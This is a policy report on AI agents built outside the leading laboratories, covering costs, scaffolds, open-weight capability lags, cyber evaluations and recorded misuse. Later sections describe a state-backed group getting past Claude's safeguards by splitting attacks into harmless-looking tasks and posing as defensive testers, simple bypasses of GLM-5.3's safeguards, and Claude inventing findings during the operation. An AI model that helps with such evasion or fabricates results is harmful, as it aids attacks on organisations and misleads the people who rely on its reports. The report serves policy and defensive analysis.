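# AI agents built outside the leading laboratories: security concerns and government responses

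## What does it take to build a capable AI agent, and who can do it?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools and run in a loop, so that it can carry out many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. A chatbot stops after answering a question, but an agent asked to repair a faulty program reads the files, changes one, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again, sometimes for hours. Companies use agents to write software and process documents, but agents can also search for weaknesses in other people's computers.

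The leading laboratories are the few companies that train the most capable models at any given time, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Anyone else who builds agents is an outside builder, whether a student with a laptop, a software firm, a gang or a ministry. Governments know where the leading laboratories are and can summon their executives, but they have no list of the outside builders and fear that some of these answer to no regulator or mean harm. How far that fear is justified depends partly on how much money, skill and permission it takes to build a capable agent.

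### What an agent consists of

The core of an AI agent is a model, now nearly always a large language model, which is a program that takes in text (and often images) and produces text. Training sets the billions or trillions of numbers inside the model, called its weights, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. On its own, the model cannot open a file or send a message, and it keeps nothing from one request to the next.

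The scaffold, which many developers call a harness, is the software around the model. It passes the goal to the model and looks for a command in the reply. If it finds one, such as a request to open a web page or run a test, it carries out the command, adds the result to the record of the work so far and sends that record back to the model for the next step. Anything the scaffold can operate in this way, such as a browser, a command line or an email account, counts as a tool. Each turn of this loop runs the model again and so uses compute, the computing power of specialised chips.

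Builders can pay for access to a hosted model, whose weights stay on the owner's servers, or use an open-weight model, whose published weights anyone can download, change and run. According to Dawn, a company can shut off a hosted model at any time, but no company or government can take back weights once they are published. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the National Law Review. Anthropic could not easily screen its users by nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone; Fable came back on 1 July. In mid-June, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, and no later order could reach the copies that people had already downloaded.

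An open-weight model discloses less than an open-source one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A builder who downloads such a model can run and alter it but could not recreate it from scratch, and so depends on someone else having paid for the training.

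### The bill an outside builder avoids

Training a frontier model is very expensive. A chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, based on data from the research group Epoch AI, puts the costliest single training run at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the figure for GPT-4 in 2023. These rough estimates understate the cost of reaching the frontier, because a laboratory must first find out what to train. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs for released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research.

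Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed comparable spending of $141 million and $216 million over roughly a year when they listed their shares. Those sums are a thirty-fifth and a twenty-third of OpenAI's figure, but still far more than a small company or a criminal group could spend on a model. Spending has since grown. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a total that does not separate training from serving customers.

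### Building the agent

An outside builder who starts from a finished model pays none of this. The quickest way to start is to rent a model. Owners charge by the token, a fragment of a word, with one price for text the model reads and a higher one for text it writes. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. At those prices, a long job in which the agent reads ten million tokens and writes one million would cost $120. It would often cost less, because an agent's scaffold resends much of the same record at every step and Anthropic charges only $0.20 per million tokens for repeated text that it has stored. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) lists the open-weight GLM 5.3 at $1.40 and $4.40, which would bring the same job to about $18.

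The average price of a paid token also fell 83% between January and November 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026). Some of that drop may come from customers moving to cheaper models.

Renting a model comes with conditions. For example, Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it has verified. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, but with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. A builder who expects a refusal, or who doesn't want any company to see what the agent is doing, will prefer to download a model.

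Open-weight models are free to download, but running the largest ones takes expensive hardware. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* has 2.8 trillion parameters (another name for weights), which take up about 1.4 terabytes at roughly four bits each. That fits on eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, which have 288 gigabytes of memory apiece. For serving many users, Moonshot recommends 64 chips or more, according to Northflank, a cloud company that sells this kind of hosting. Denain and Wu assume that an older Nvidia chip rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At that rate, 64 chips would cost about $100 to $190 an hour, and newer chips cost more. A small company could afford this for a project, but most hobbyists could not, and would either pay to use a hosted open-weight model or run a smaller one. Epoch AI found in 2025 that open models running on consumer hardware matched the performance of leading models within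 a year, so a hobbyist who chooses a smaller model would mainly have to wait longer for the same performance.

The next requirement is a scaffold. The basic loop is short enough for a competent programmer to write, but few need to because free scaffolds exist, including OpenClaw, which people install on their own computers. Moonshot also offers its own scaffold for Kimi K3.

Some builders then fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further to change what it can or will do. They might train it on a few thousand worked examples of the task, or reward it for solving tasks. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* describes how the financial technology company Ramp and the accounting firm EY are tuning Nvidia's open models to handle financial documents. Fine-tuning can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Only someone who holds the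 weights can fine-tune a model entirely without its owner's knowledge.

Many people tinker in this way, but counts of published models are a poor guide to how many. Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, held more than 170,000 derivatives of the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models by the end of November 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). One of the largest sources of derivatives on the site is Unsloth, a community account that, according to Constellation Research, publishes compressed versions and versions ready for fine-tuning. But an earlier Hugging Face survey, summarised by the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), found that 85.6% of the models on the site had been downloaded fewer than 200 times in total. Models with more than 100 billion parameters made up 1% of downloads among models of known size. Most of the Qwen derivatives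 are probably experiments, format conversions and copies that hardly anyone uses, and the number of people who have built a capable agent on one is unknown.

### How much a good scaffold adds

The low cost of the later steps would matter little if they did little to improve a model. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) argued early on that such steps add a lot. They reviewed techniques that improve a model after its main training, such as teaching it to use a browser, arranging copies of it into an agent or choosing the best of many attempted answers. To compare these techniques, they defined a compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with a technique, and a model without the technique would need an estimated training compute of C′ to reach the same score, the gain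 is C′/C.

Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and some above 20. Toolformer, a fairly small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, outscored GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3 had taken about twenty times as much compute to train. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% of the compute of Toolformer's original training. The techniques generally took less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. If GPT-4 cost $50 million to train, the estimate Davidson and colleagues use, those shares would be $500,000 and $5,000, before wages. Other techniques need no training but use more compute when the model runs. One agent design had a gain above 10 on a programming test and used about eighty times the usual compute for each problem.

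These figures are open to some doubt. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on papers by other researchers, who had reason to pick tests that made their techniques look good. Many of the gains apply only in one narrow field, and combining techniques probably does not multiply their gains. The measure cannot be used for most agents, because a model on its own cannot browse the web and so has no score to compare.

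Better evidence on scaffolds came in September 2026, when the ARC Prize foundation tested one model, GPT-6 Astra, with two of them. The test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small unfamiliar games without instructions, and the score depends on how few moves the player needs compared with people. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the best result with the foundation's Standard scaffold was 62.7%. With a second scaffold, the Provider Adapter, it was 99.9%. The two figures come from different settings for how long the model reasons, but at equal settings the gap is about as wide or wider:

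| Reasoning setting | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |

The last row is striking because, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra with reasoning set to "none" in the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum reasoning in the Standard scaffold by 34 points and cost less.

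The difference lies in memory. The Standard scaffold carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it grows too long. OpenAI had found the same effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official scaffold discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize's later results are consistent with its finding.

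Changing the scaffold does not always have this effect. Moonshot AI lists scores for Kimi K3 on two programming benchmarks, with two scaffolds each. On DeepSWE, the model scored 67.5 in Moonshot's own test and 67.3, with a different scaffold, on the benchmark's official leaderboard. On its in-house benchmark, Moonshot measured 72.9 and 73.7. All of those scaffolds were made for programming work, and it seems likely that a scaffold can ruin a model's performance by losing its memory, while competent scaffolds for the same kind of task produce similar scores. This helps outside builders, who need a sound scaffold and can often get one free. The Provider Adapter relies on features that OpenAI designed for its own hosted model, but with open weights the builder can keep the memory directly: Moonshot AI returns Kimi K3's reasoning as text and instructs developers to pass it back at each step.

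### Who the outside builders are

Because these steps cost little, very different kinds of people take them. The table sorts these people by their goals, resources and legal jurisdiction.

| Outside builder | Usual aims | Resources | Law it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists and open-source communities | Learning, convenience, sharing tools | A home computer or a small rental budget; volunteers' code | Ordinary criminal, copyright and liability law; little supervision specific to AI |
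| Small companies | Products to sell, cheaper office work | A few engineers, rented chips, investors' money | Company, consumer and data-protection law; contracts with customers and model owners |
| Laboratories in other jurisdictions | Profit, national self-reliance | From modest public funds to hundreds of millions of dollars a year or more | The home government's law; foreign export controls on chips and models |
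| Criminal groups | Fraud, theft, extortion | Criminal income, stolen accounts and card details | Criminal law nearly everywhere; weak enforcement across borders |
| Armed groups | Military and political ends, propaganda | Uneven; sometimes a state sponsor | The law of the state they fight and the laws of war; no regulator they obey |
| Sanctioned or hostile states | Espionage, military advantage, sometimes revenue | State budgets and trained staff; restricted access to chips | Their own law, which they can change; international law and foreign sanctions |

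The rows overlap, since a state can hire criminals and a commercial laboratory can work for its government. Laboratories in other jurisdictions also sometimes build on one another's models. According to the National Law Review, the United Arab Emirates' K2 Think and the current version of Singapore's SEA-LION both build on Alibaba's Qwen. A national project may therefore consist largely of fine-tuning another developer's weights.

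Debate about these builders tends to treat having fewer resources, being less regulated and being less responsible as the same thing, but in practice a builder can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others. Resources include money, chips and skilled staff. Regulation depends on which rules apply to a builder and whether anyone can enforce them. A responsible builder takes care to prevent harm and answers for it when it happens.

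Hobbyists usually have few resources and face little regulation, since many AI-specific duties begin only above a certain size of model or company. This doesn't make them careless, but hobbyists with the same budget can differ in how careful they are. One might run an agent on a spare computer with a spending limit and no access to a bank account, which is responsible by any ordinary standard, while another might irresponsibly give the same agent every password in the house.

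Mozilla describes two small builders. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model and published its weights, data and training code. These are models rather than agents, and Mozilla campaigns for open AI and picks examples that support its case. Still, both builders probably took more care over consent and disclosure than any country's law required.

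A hostile state's intelligence service, by contrast, has ample money and staff and answers to no outside authority. "Less regulated" doesn't quite describe a criminal group, since the law already forbids fraud and extortion whatever software the group uses. The group escapes enforcement, and it would ignore a new requirement to register its agents, while a hobbyist would comply.

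## How far do outside builders trail the leading laboratories?

Almost all outside builders start from a model that someone else trained. Those who want a model that no company can switch off have to download its weights, so their agents can be only about as good as the best open-weight models. The capability lag is the time open-weight models take to match a level of ability that a leading laboratory has reached. Most estimates from 2026 fall between three and eight months. The strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies such as Z.ai, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, which are themselves outside builders and supply models to many of the others.

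yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives a simple way to calculate the lag. Take an open model that came out on date D with a score of S, find the earliest date T on which any closed model scored at least S, and the lag is D − T. In June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several difficult tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5, by then the best closed model, scored 60. If the leading laboratories speed up, an open model that stays 3.4 months behind them will fall further behind in what it can do.

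Such figures also measure the lag from the day of release, although a laboratory may have had the model for months by then. The lag behind the laboratories' private models is therefore longer. Developers sometimes also briefly delay making a model's weights available for download. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced in August that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

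### General ability

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the lag at three months and 7 points.

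The change from three months to four may be noise. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index, with a confidence interval from 148.4 to 159.3. That interval includes the scores of both GPT-5 (150.0) and GPT-5.5 (158.2). Averaging over several models reduces this error, but probably not enough to make a one-month difference meaningful.

The US government's evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), estimates longer lags. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had assessed, and found it about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In July, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025, six months before GLM-5.2 came out.

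Some of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public benchmarks with results on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. It finds a similar trend in both, but the public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If Epoch's index had the same bias, its four-month gap would become about eight months, as in CAISI's result for DeepSeek. Private tests could also overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and some of these companies may run the models badly.

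Developers have a financial incentive to score well on public benchmarks. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* reports that scores on the Artificial Analysis index and similar rankings directly affect the share prices of companies such as Z.ai and help them raise money. It adds that many laboratories buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind. Training on this data can improve a model's benchmark scores more than its performance on other work.

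The lag also varies by skill. In September 2026, Epoch AI tested how well models understood photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. The best score had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind, according to its *Open-weight models*. The test used only 60 photographs from three pieces of furniture, so it is weak evidence on its own.

### Breaking into computers

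Governments have paid particular attention to hacking. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published earlier by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), used other people's data to estimate a general lag of four to eight months. In July 2026, AISI published its own measurements, from two kinds of test, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

One test was a set of 70 short tasks, such as reverse engineering a program or attacking a website. The easiest need some technical background, and the hardest need at least ten years of cybersecurity experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

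The other was a complete attack on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", which has about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. A model starts with initial access to the network and may use up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models of its time at hacking.

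From these results, AISI concluded that recent open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. It gave less weight to the simulated networks because it had only a few. When a model stalls halfway through one, it is also hard to know whether it lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. AISI did little to tune the open models, so it probably understated their ability slightly.

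A few months can make the difference between a partial break-in and a complete one. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, reached step 11 of 32 on average. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts in April, and a later version finished in 6 of 10. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the open-weight model Kimi K3, released in July, reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best US models, and finished the attack in 1 of 10 attempts. It could thus occasionally do what Mythos Preview had done three to four months earlier, but much less reliably than the best closed models of its time.

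Ten attempts are too few to measure reliability well, because one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%, at the 95% confidence level. Even if the true rate is 10%, an attacker who can keep trying has a better than even chance of succeeding within seven independent attempts. Repeated attempts are easy on the simulated network, which has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. On a well-defended network, the first failure might alert the owner and end the attack.

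Kimi K3 was much weaker at writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw in software to take control of it. UK AISI and CAISI tested this with ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model earns credit for each stage it completes, from reaching the faulty code to running code of its own choice on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, while the most capable closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, a separate study by the security firm Irregular, was more favourable and found Kimi K3 strong on short technical tasks, including some browser attacks.

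The two institutes ran the US models with their outer safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do. The comparison therefore shows how far ahead the US laboratories are, but a criminal cares more about which model will help. Kimi K3 did not refuse to attempt exploits or attacks in the same tests, so a weaker open model may be the best hacking tool available to someone whom Anthropic or OpenAI would turn away.

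GLM-5.3, which followed in August, was considerably better at exploits. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares it with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier and given only to selected defenders. In their tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers come to see open weights as dangerous. CAISI, which has no such interest, also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, but put it about four months behind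 the leading US systems.

In October, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reached a longer estimate for the same model with Epoch's index of hacking ability. The main estimates are as follows:

| Open-weight model | Ability measured | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months | CAISI, via Digital Watch |
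| GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 months | CAISI, via The Straits Times |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

The evaluators use different tests, and the closed models they compare against come out weeks or months apart. A slightly different score can therefore match an open model with an older or newer closed one and change the estimated lag by a month or two. Two evaluators may agree about how good GLM-5.3 is even if one estimates a lag of four months and the other six.

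In a joint report with the House select committee on China in late 2026, the House Committee on Homeland Security declared that the assumption of a safe six-month American lead no longer held in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. It cited Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview, in which the lag was about five months, only slightly less than six. The committee has a stronger case that the lead is not safe, because a model that can write exploits is dangerous to an unprepared hospital even if a better one exists.

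Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attacks modelled on real incidents, each with several interdependent stages. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, moving across several machines and repairing its own scripts when they failed. That was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate test, though the two tests were not identical.

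Results like these can also overstate a model's ability. In another of Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws the testers had planted in open-source code. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), code memorized during training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs examined. A model that has memorized the original code can find the planted change by comparison, which would not help it with a program absent from its training data. Irregular had found the same behavior in closed models, so the effect of memorization on absolute scores is clearer than its effect on the lag.

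Memory is less of a worry in an experiment that Epoch AI published at the end of October. Firefox's developers, like those of many open-source programs, publish the code that fixes a security flaw before the update reaches users. Someone who reads the fix can work out what was wrong and attack people who do not have the update yet. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working exploits for six releases of Firefox. Each exploit cost about $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim.

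### Why the lag is so short

Training a model to any fixed level of ability costs less over time, because chips get cheaper and training methods improve. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown describe two effects of this trend. More people can afford to reach that level (the access effect), and the richest developers use the same savings to train better models than before (the performance effect). A small company can therefore match last year's best models while the leading laboratories stay ahead.

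The protection that lead offers depends on the target. An agent that can defraud pensioners or break into a poorly maintained office network can still do so after OpenAI releases a better model. But a bank that uses the newest model to find and fix its own security flaws may be safe from attackers whose model is six months older.

The access effect is slow for a builder who must pay for training. Suppose a training run costs $500 million and the builder can spend $1 million. The cost must then fall by a factor of 500, which takes ln 500 / ln r years if it falls by a factor of r each year. The wait is 5.7 years if costs fall threefold a year, 3.5 years at sixfold and 2.2 years at sixteenfold. These estimates don't account for the failed experiments that precede a successful run.

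The wait is much shorter for a company with a larger budget. A developer that can spend $100 million on the run needs the cost to fall only fivefold, which takes about eleven months at the sixfold rate and seven at the sixteenfold rate. If that developer then publishes its weights, the builder with $1 million doesn't have to wait for training costs to fall further. Most outside builders are only months behind because richer ones train models and publish the weights.

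Epoch AI's estimates show how far the compute needed to train a capable model had fallen by early 2026. GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP) to train and scored 126 on Epoch's index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, little more than a quarter as much, and scored 148. GPT-5, released less than six months before Kimi K2.5, scored 150 with about eleven times as much training compute as Kimi K2.5, although Epoch calls its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative. These estimates leave out compute used for experiments.

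A developer can also improve a model without repeating the most expensive part of its training, the first stage, which produces a base model from vast amounts of text. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions, use tools and solve problems. Z.ai says on its model page, *GLM-5.3*, that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from post-training. GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on tests of exploitation, and Z.ai writes that hacking ability developed faster than it had expected. The company ran these comparisons itself, but the outside tests also found a large improvement over two months.

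### Learning from another model's answers

Developers can get some of their post-training material from a rival's model through distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher many questions or tasks, collects the answers and trains the student to produce them. For an agent, each answer may be a complete record of a job, including the commands the teacher gave, the errors it met and how it recovered. Without the teacher, the developer would have to produce these worked solutions with human experts or by long trial and error.

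The student learns more from each answer if the developer has the teacher's weights. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. It might give one token 70%, another 20%, and divide the rest among thousands of others. A developer with the weights can train the student to match all of these probabilities, which contain information about the answers the teacher didn't give. A customer of a hosted model usually sees only the teacher's final text and must collect many more answers to teach the student the same thing.

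Laboratories routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones. The dispute is about Chinese developers distilling American models without permission. After testing Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in June 2026, researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested it might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment.

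The House Committee on Homeland Security goes further, writing that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which hide where a customer is, to collect the outputs of American models. It also finds that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted this way. In the same finding, the committee says American firms help supply the data on which Chinese developers train, so some of what those developers get from the United States is obtained without fraud. The committee was arguing for penalties and for an American alternative to Chinese models.

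The evidence is mixed on how much developers who collect a rival model's answers owe their success to them. Kimi K3 topped a major coding leaderboard ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, according to the National Law Review, but it completed no exploits on ExploitBench. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training on another model's answers, may explain the weak hacking results. This is plausible because American hosted models answer most programming questions but refuse many requests for exploits, so there are fewer exploit answers to copy. It remains a hypothesis, and Moonshot may simply have trained the model less on hacking.

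GLM-5.1, an earlier Z.ai model, is harder to explain as a copy. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* reports that it beat Claude Opus 4.6 on ten security scenarios built around flaws the testers had found themselves, one of which allowed them to take over accounts at a large American bank. Because the flaws were not public, neither model could have learned the answers in advance. A model trained only to imitate another should not outperform it on new problems, although a distilled model can if its developer adds other training. GLM-5.3 is also hard to explain as a copy, because it came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, so Z.ai would have had little opportunity to query it.

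Distillation probably saves Chinese developers time in fields where American models answer freely, but nobody knows how much longer the lag would be without it. Even if distillation stopped completely, falling costs and post-training would still narrow the gap, and the weights already published would stay in circulation.

### What outside builders still lack

A builder who has the weights of an excellent model still has to pay for every step the agent takes. On AISI's simulated network, an attempt with 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A thousand such attempts would cost about $46,000 with GLM-5.2, which an established criminal group could afford but most individuals could not. The same number with DeepSeek's model would cost $1,190, but each attempt would not get as far.

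Lower prices help to explain why many users accept models that trail the leading ones. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. When it compared Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28. National Law Review reports that Chinese models accounted for roughly 61% of the tokens processed on OpenRouter in mid-2026.

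Builders who want to run the largest models privately lose some of this advantage. Kimi K3 divides most of its 2.8 trillion parameters among 896 groups, known as experts, and uses 16 of them for each token. Only 104 billion parameters are active at a time, according to Moonshot AI, but the chips must hold every parameter in memory because the next token may need different experts. A hosting company with thousands of customers keeps the whole model in use, while someone running a single agent pays for the same memory and leaves most of it idle.

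Compute is also concentrated in China and the US, which together have about nine-tenths of the capacity used to build frontier models, according to the National Law Review. An outside builder elsewhere can rent enough chips to run a few agents. Running hundreds of thousands of them, or training a rival to GPT-6 Astra, is harder, and export controls on chips make it harder still for some builders.

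Skilled people are scarce as well. Most of the engineers who know how to keep a large training run stable, or how to reward a model for good work without teaching it to cheat, already have well-paid jobs. Builders who use published weights do not need such a team, but they must still choose the tools, notice when the agent goes wrong and judge its results. Evaluators have this expertise, so their estimates reflect what a competent team can get from an open model. A beginner with the same weights may be further behind than the published lag suggests.

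Private data may be the hardest of these to obtain. A company that hosts a popular model can see what tasks customers give it, where it fails and how they correct it, and can train on this data where its terms allow. A developer whose users run the weights on their own machines sees none of this. That privacy is one of the main reasons people use open weights, but it leaves developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai without some of the data they need to catch up. They can buy data, or make up part of the gap by distillation.

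Hardware matters most to people who want to run an agent at home. The 2025 estimate put models that run on consumer hardware a year or less behind the leading ones, and it is still the newest of its kind on Epoch AI's list of studies of open models. If that lag held for hacking, a home computer could run a model comparable to Mythos Preview by about April 2027. But the estimate is more than a year old and concerns general ability. The ability to carry out long attacks may be harder to fit into a small model, because an agent has to keep track of a lot of text and one early mistake can spoil everything that follows.

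## What have outside actors done with autonomous AI so far?

People outside the leading laboratories have used AI agents for espionage, extortion and writing software for weapons. In the best-documented cases, a person chose the victim and made the main decisions, while the agent did most of the other work. There is little evidence that these people used open-weight models. Most used hosted models from American companies, often with a cover story or someone else's account. Much of the evidence comes from those companies.

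### Espionage by state-backed groups

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. In the ten days after detecting the campaign, it banned the group's accounts and notified affected organisations.

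The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's hosted programming agent, and built its own scaffold around it. The scaffold split each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own and assigned them to several copies of Claude. The operators also pretended to be employees of cybersecurity firms doing defensive testing. Most of their hacking tools were free, publicly available programs, so the scaffold was the main thing they had to build.

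Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People picked the targets and approved the important steps, such as the move from reconnaissance to attack and the choice of which data to take. In one example, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours going through a victim's database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing what it found.

Anthropic based the estimate on the speed and volume of requests, so it measures the amount of work done, not its importance. An ordinary scanning program also carries out thousands of steps without a person. Claude decided what to do next based on what it found, which is stronger evidence of autonomy than the number of steps. For example, it worked out which stolen passwords opened which systems and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service.

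Claude also slowed the group down by often overstating its findings and sometimes inventing them. It reported login details that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outside researchers doubted parts of this account. Toby Murray, a computer security researcher at the University of Melbourne, pointed out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as the addresses of an attacker's servers, that other organisations can look for in their own records. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*, Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group wanted to see logs.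 A column in SC Media noted that such disclosures usually come with statements from victims and analysis by independent researchers. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* describes disagreement about how autonomous the operation was.

These objections do not show that Anthropic was wrong, but only Anthropic holds the full records, and it benefits if people believe that its model is powerful and its monitoring works. Its next large report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers December 2025 to August 2026 and addresses some of the criticism by including indicators of compromise for several cases.

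One of those cases, GTG-20006, is a Russian espionage operation that Anthropic links to the group Midnight Blizzard. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole hundreds of gigabytes of data. Its agents checked whether security products could detect the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt it until they no longer could. Defenders normally slow attackers down by publishing ways to recognise their tools, because skilled people then have to spend time reworking them. Agents can do that work with little skilled labour. In July 2026, Microsoft had independently described another part of the operation, an attack through hotel Wi-Fi.

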